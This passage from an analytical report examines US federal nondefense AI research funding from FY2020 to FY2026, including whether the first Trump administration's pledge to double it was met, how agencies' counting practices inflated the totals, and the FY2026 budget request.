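| Full AI count, nondefense ($ million) | FY2021 request | FY2021 enacted | FY2021 actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 831.2 | 582.0 | 673.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 176.8 | 333.6 | 525.3 |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 124.5 | 124.4 | 139.8 |
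| Agriculture Department | 129.6 | 145.2 | 145.2 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.7 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| All others | 187.7 | 317.4 | 237.7 |
| Total | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | 1,753.7 |

The National Science Foundation did not get the large AI increase that made up most of what the White House had advertised in February 2020. The foundation's enacted AI figure was $249 million below the request and slightly below the $592.4 million it reported for FY2020. This is probably because Congress rejected the cuts to the foundation's other research that would have paid for the AI increase in Trump's budget. Congress raised the foundation's whole budget by only about $210 million, less than the $321.5 million that the AI increase alone required. The foundation's AI research funding did not pass the level requested for FY2021 until FY2025, when it reached an estimated $890.1 million.

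The Office of Science received almost exactly the amount requested for AI. Its AI research funding more than doubled in a year, from $66.2 million in FY2020 to $139.8 million in FY2021, while its total budget rose by less than 1%. This is the best example of an agency giving AI a larger share of the money it had, as section 4 of the 2019 order called for.

The rest of the total depended on offices that Trump had wanted to shrink and on the National Institutes of Health. The request included only $4.3 million for AI research at the Energy Department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy. After Congress preserved its budget, the office estimated its AI research at $92.2 million, but it later reported an actual figure of $29.4 million. The National Institutes of Health had planned to cut AI research but reported three times the requested amount, in large part because of how it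 counts such research.

### The National AI Initiative Act

On 1 January 2021, five days after Trump signed the FY2021 appropriations, Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act was part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons and Congress passed over his veto.

The act authorized about $6.3 billion for AI research from FY2021 through FY2025. Roughly $4.8 billion was for the National Science Foundation, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department and $390 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Agencies could not spend any of it under the authorization alone. The act could hardly have affected FY2021 funding, since Congress had already settled that year's appropriations.

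| FY2021 ($ million) | Authorized by the act | AI research reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 868.0 | 673.6 |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | 200.0 | 209.3 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 64.0 | 32.1 |

The foundation's authorization matches the $868.1 million it requested for that year, so Congress endorsed the increase in one law but did not fund it in another. The gap remained in FY2023, when the act authorized about $957 million for the foundation's AI work and the foundation reported $773.0 million.

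The act had a more lasting effect on reporting. Agencies had been counting their AI research spending because of the 2019 order, which a later president could have revoked. The act requires the Office of Science and Technology Policy to send Congress an annual AI budget covering the past, current and coming fiscal years, with a separate breakdown for a set of new research institutes. The count has continued under three administrations.

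The supplements for the FY2022, FY2023 and FY2025 budgets all appeared in November or December, after the fiscal year had begun. The FY2026 supplement appeared in May 2026, a year after the request it describes. Members of Congress would usually have had to decide on a budget before they could see how much AI research it contained.

### The AI research institutes

The National AI Research Institutes are among the few parts of the AI total that can be tracked by name. Each is a group of universities and other partners working on one theme, such as farming, weather prediction or the mathematics of machine learning. The National Science Foundation leads the programme, and other agencies pay for some of the institutes. Seven opened in 2020 and eleven more in 2021, and most receive about $4 million a year.

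Agencies reported spending $33.6 million on the institutes in FY2020, $96.2 million in FY2021, $77.9 million in FY2022 and $118.5 million in FY2023, according to the supplements and NITRD's summaries of them. The total varies partly because the foundation pays for several years of some grants at once. One institute, which works on making research computing easier to use, received $12.0 million in FY2021, and the FY2022 request included nothing for it.

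These were new organizations doing work that had not existed under another label before 2020, which can be said of little else in the count. But they made up only about 5% of civilian AI research in FY2021, and the other 95% is much harder to trace.

### Did spending double?

The pledge was to double the $973.5 million requested for FY2020, which gives a target of $1,947 million for FY2022.

Spending was well on the way to doubling before the pledge could have had any effect. In August 2020, agencies estimated their enacted AI funding for FY2020 at $1,118.3 million. After the year ended, they reported $1,426.0 million, excluding emergency pandemic funding. That was 46% above the baseline, and Congress had set the FY2020 budgets before Trump made the pledge. The National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Agriculture Department account for $287 million of the $308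 million difference between the estimate and the reported total.

Congress had not given these agencies more money in the meantime. They either chose more AI projects than they had expected to or counted more of their projects as AI. The Agriculture Department's main grant-making institute raised its FY2020 figure from $36.2 million to $110.2 million, and then reported exactly $123.9 million as its enacted and actual figures for FY2021, its request and enacted figures for FY2022 and its request for FY2023. Real budgets don't stay that still, so the number looks like a placeholder. (The institute's actual figure for FY2023 was $80.6 million.)

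ARPA-E's AI research had dropped to zero in the August 2020 estimate, and the agency again reported none in the FY2020 report, after the year was over. Since its budget was rising, the agency more likely changed what it counted as AI research than stopped all work on AI.

In FY2021, the last year whose appropriations Trump signed in his first term, civilian AI spending was $1,753.7 million, 80% above the baseline and $193 million short of the target.

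For FY2022, Joe Biden's administration requested $1,670.2 million for civilian AI research, which FedScoop described as a proposal to increase funding "once again", by 8.8% over the enacted FY2021 level. The request was $277 million below Trump's target and, as the final FY2021 figures later showed, below what agencies had spent that year. After Congress passed the FY2022 appropriations, agencies estimated funding at $1,728.2 million, still 11% below the target, so the pledge failed whether judged by requests or by enacted funding.

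Judged by actual spending, the pledge to double nondefense AI research funding was almost certainly met, but the published figures no longer show this directly. Until 2021 the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA withheld their core AI figures, so NITRD's headline total for AI covered only civilian spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) was the first to include the defense figures in that total. It still gave separate nondefense totals, but later supplements did not. NITRD reports $2,914.1 million of actual AI spending for FY2022, and comparing this total, which includes defense, with the civilian 2019 baseline would make spending appear to have tripled.

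The defense agencies had estimated their share of FY2022 spending at $822.1 million, including $456.7 million at DARPA. Subtracting the $822.1 million from the final total leaves about $2,092 million for the civilian agencies, 115% above the baseline. This figure is approximate because the defense estimate predates the final total. But the civilian agencies would have missed the target only if defense spending had exceeded $967 million, and it was about $650 million in both FY2021 and FY2023.

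| Full AI count ($ million) | All agencies | Defense Department and DARPA | Nondefense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FY2021 actual | 2,409.6 | 655.9 | 1,753.7 |
| FY2022 enacted | 2,550.3 | 822.1 | 1,728.2 |
| FY2022 actual | 2,914.1 | about 822 | about 2,092 |
| FY2023 actual | 3,121.9 | 650.9 | 2,471.0 |
| FY2024 enacted | 2,977.5 | 714.5 | 2,263.0 |
| FY2024 actual | 3,911.3 | 805.6 | 3,105.7 |
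| FY2025 estimate | 4,191.3 | 854.5 | 3,336.8 |
| FY2026 request | 2,822.8 | 636.1 | 2,186.7 |

Spending reached the target on time, in FY2022, under Biden. His administration wrote that year's budget request, he signed the appropriations, and his agencies spent the money. But about four-fifths of the increase had already occurred by FY2021.

In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, a White House statement said his first administration had "committed to doubling" AI research. That is accurate as worded, since it refers to the commitment, not the result. Trump never sent Congress a budget in his first term that would have doubled the baseline. His FY2021 request was 54% above it, and he left office before the FY2022 budget was due.

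### How much of the growth was new research?

The low baseline made doubling much easier. Civilian spending did not reach $2,237 million, double the enacted estimate for FY2020, until FY2023. It reached $2,852 million, double what agencies actually reported for FY2020, in FY2024. Actual spending rose by about 47% between FY2020 and FY2022, the period in which the pledge could have made a difference.

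The AI crosscut also grew much faster than core AI. By the same method of subtraction, civilian core AI grew 80%, from $654.4 million in the baseline to about $1,180 million in FY2022. The crosscut nearly tripled, from $319.1 million to about $913 million. Agencies have more discretion over the crosscut figure because they must decide what fraction of each project to count.

The National Institutes of Health are the extreme case. They reported no crosscut in the 2019 count. For FY2020 they reported $212.1 million, and by FY2023 the crosscut was $775.3 million out of a full AI count of $1,071.9 million, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). That was 43% of all civilian AI spending.

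The institutes apparently arrive at these sums by working out what share of each category involves AI and applying that share to every year in the table. In the FY2022 supplement, the AI share of their research on large-scale data is 9.6% for the past year, the current year and the request. The share is also the same across all three columns in later supplements, at 17.8% in the FY2023 supplement, 30.5% in FY2025 and 40.3% in FY2026.

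If so, their "enacted" and "requested" AI figures are planned spending on data research multiplied by a recent estimate of how much of that research uses AI. The estimate may well be right. Machine learning spread quickly through biomedical research in these years, and the share could have risen from a tenth to two-fifths. But the count doesn't distinguish a new programme of AI research from a genetics project that a laboratory would have run anyway and that now uses machine learning.

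Without the National Institutes of Health, the baseline is $771.0 million, and spending by the other civilian agencies was 81% above it in FY2023. Their spending first exceeded twice the baseline in FY2024, two years after the deadline. Relabelling can't easily explain all of that growth, so AI research probably did increase substantially, though more slowly than the headline figure.

At least one error lowered the AI total instead of raising it. The FY2023 supplement lists $14.8 million for the Department of Veterans Affairs in FY2021 under communication networks and nothing under AI, although the text of the same document attributes the department's growth to its AI institute.

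Like its predecessor, the Biden administration presented a change in counting as a change in policy. In the opening letter of the FY2023 supplement, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, wrote that a $1.8 billion increase in requested computing research "emphasizes the Biden Administration's commitment" to trustworthy AI and equity. But a few pages later, the supplement attributes the same $1.8 billion to the defense agencies' decision to report their AI figures.

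### From FY2023 to December 2026

Civilian AI spending kept growing after the deadline, to $2,471.0 million in FY2023 and $3,105.7 million in FY2024. Agencies had estimated enacted FY2024 funding at $2,263.0 million, which was more than a quarter too low. The later figures slightly overstate the growth because they include emergency and other supplemental funds, which earlier supplements listed separately. These funds made up at least $78 million of the FY2024 civilian total.

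Trump's FY2026 request, which he sent to Congress in May 2025, would have reversed the growth. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) lists a request of $2,822.8 million for AI research across all agencies, down from an estimated $4,191.3 million in FY2025. Funding for the civilian agencies would have fallen 34%, from $3,336.8 million to $2,186.7 million. The supplement calls this a "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven strategy".

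It offers two explanations for the lower figures: agencies usually spend more than they request in high-priority fields, and they were looking for savings. The first is partly convincing, since actual AI spending had exceeded the request in every year for which both figures are available. A fairer comparison is therefore with Biden's FY2025 request of $2,640.0 million for civilian AI research. Trump's FY2026 request was 17% lower, so underestimating accounts for perhaps half of the drop, and the rest is a cut.

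The request partly protected AI at the National Science Foundation. It would have cut the foundation's computing research by 57%, from $1,961.9 million to $836.4 million, but its core AI research by only 25%. Core AI's share of computing research would have risen from 28% the year before to almost half. The foundation's crosscut AI spending, which was part of other projects, would have fallen from $340.7 million to $104.7 million as those projects were cut.

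Elsewhere, the FY2026 request showed little sign that AI was a priority. At the National Institutes of Health, funding for AI research would have fallen by 41%, the same as for computing research as a whole, as one would expect if the AI figure is a fixed share of the total. The Energy Department's civilian offices would have lost 20% of their AI research funding but only 16% of their computing research funding. The FY2020 request, the first under the order, proposed a slight increase for core AI and cuts to other fields, while the FY2026 request proposed cuts to both.

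Congress again refused most of the cuts. In January 2026 it gave the National Science Foundation $8.75 billion, compared with Trump's request of $3.9 billion, and the Office of Science about $8.4 billion, slightly more than in FY2025. It also rejected a proposed cut of about 40% to the National Institutes of Health. Under these laws, the agencies can fund far more AI research than the president requested. The May 2026 supplement still listed only the requested amount for FY2026, with a note that final spending might differ.

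In September 2026 an order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and NITRD's AI working group now bears that name.
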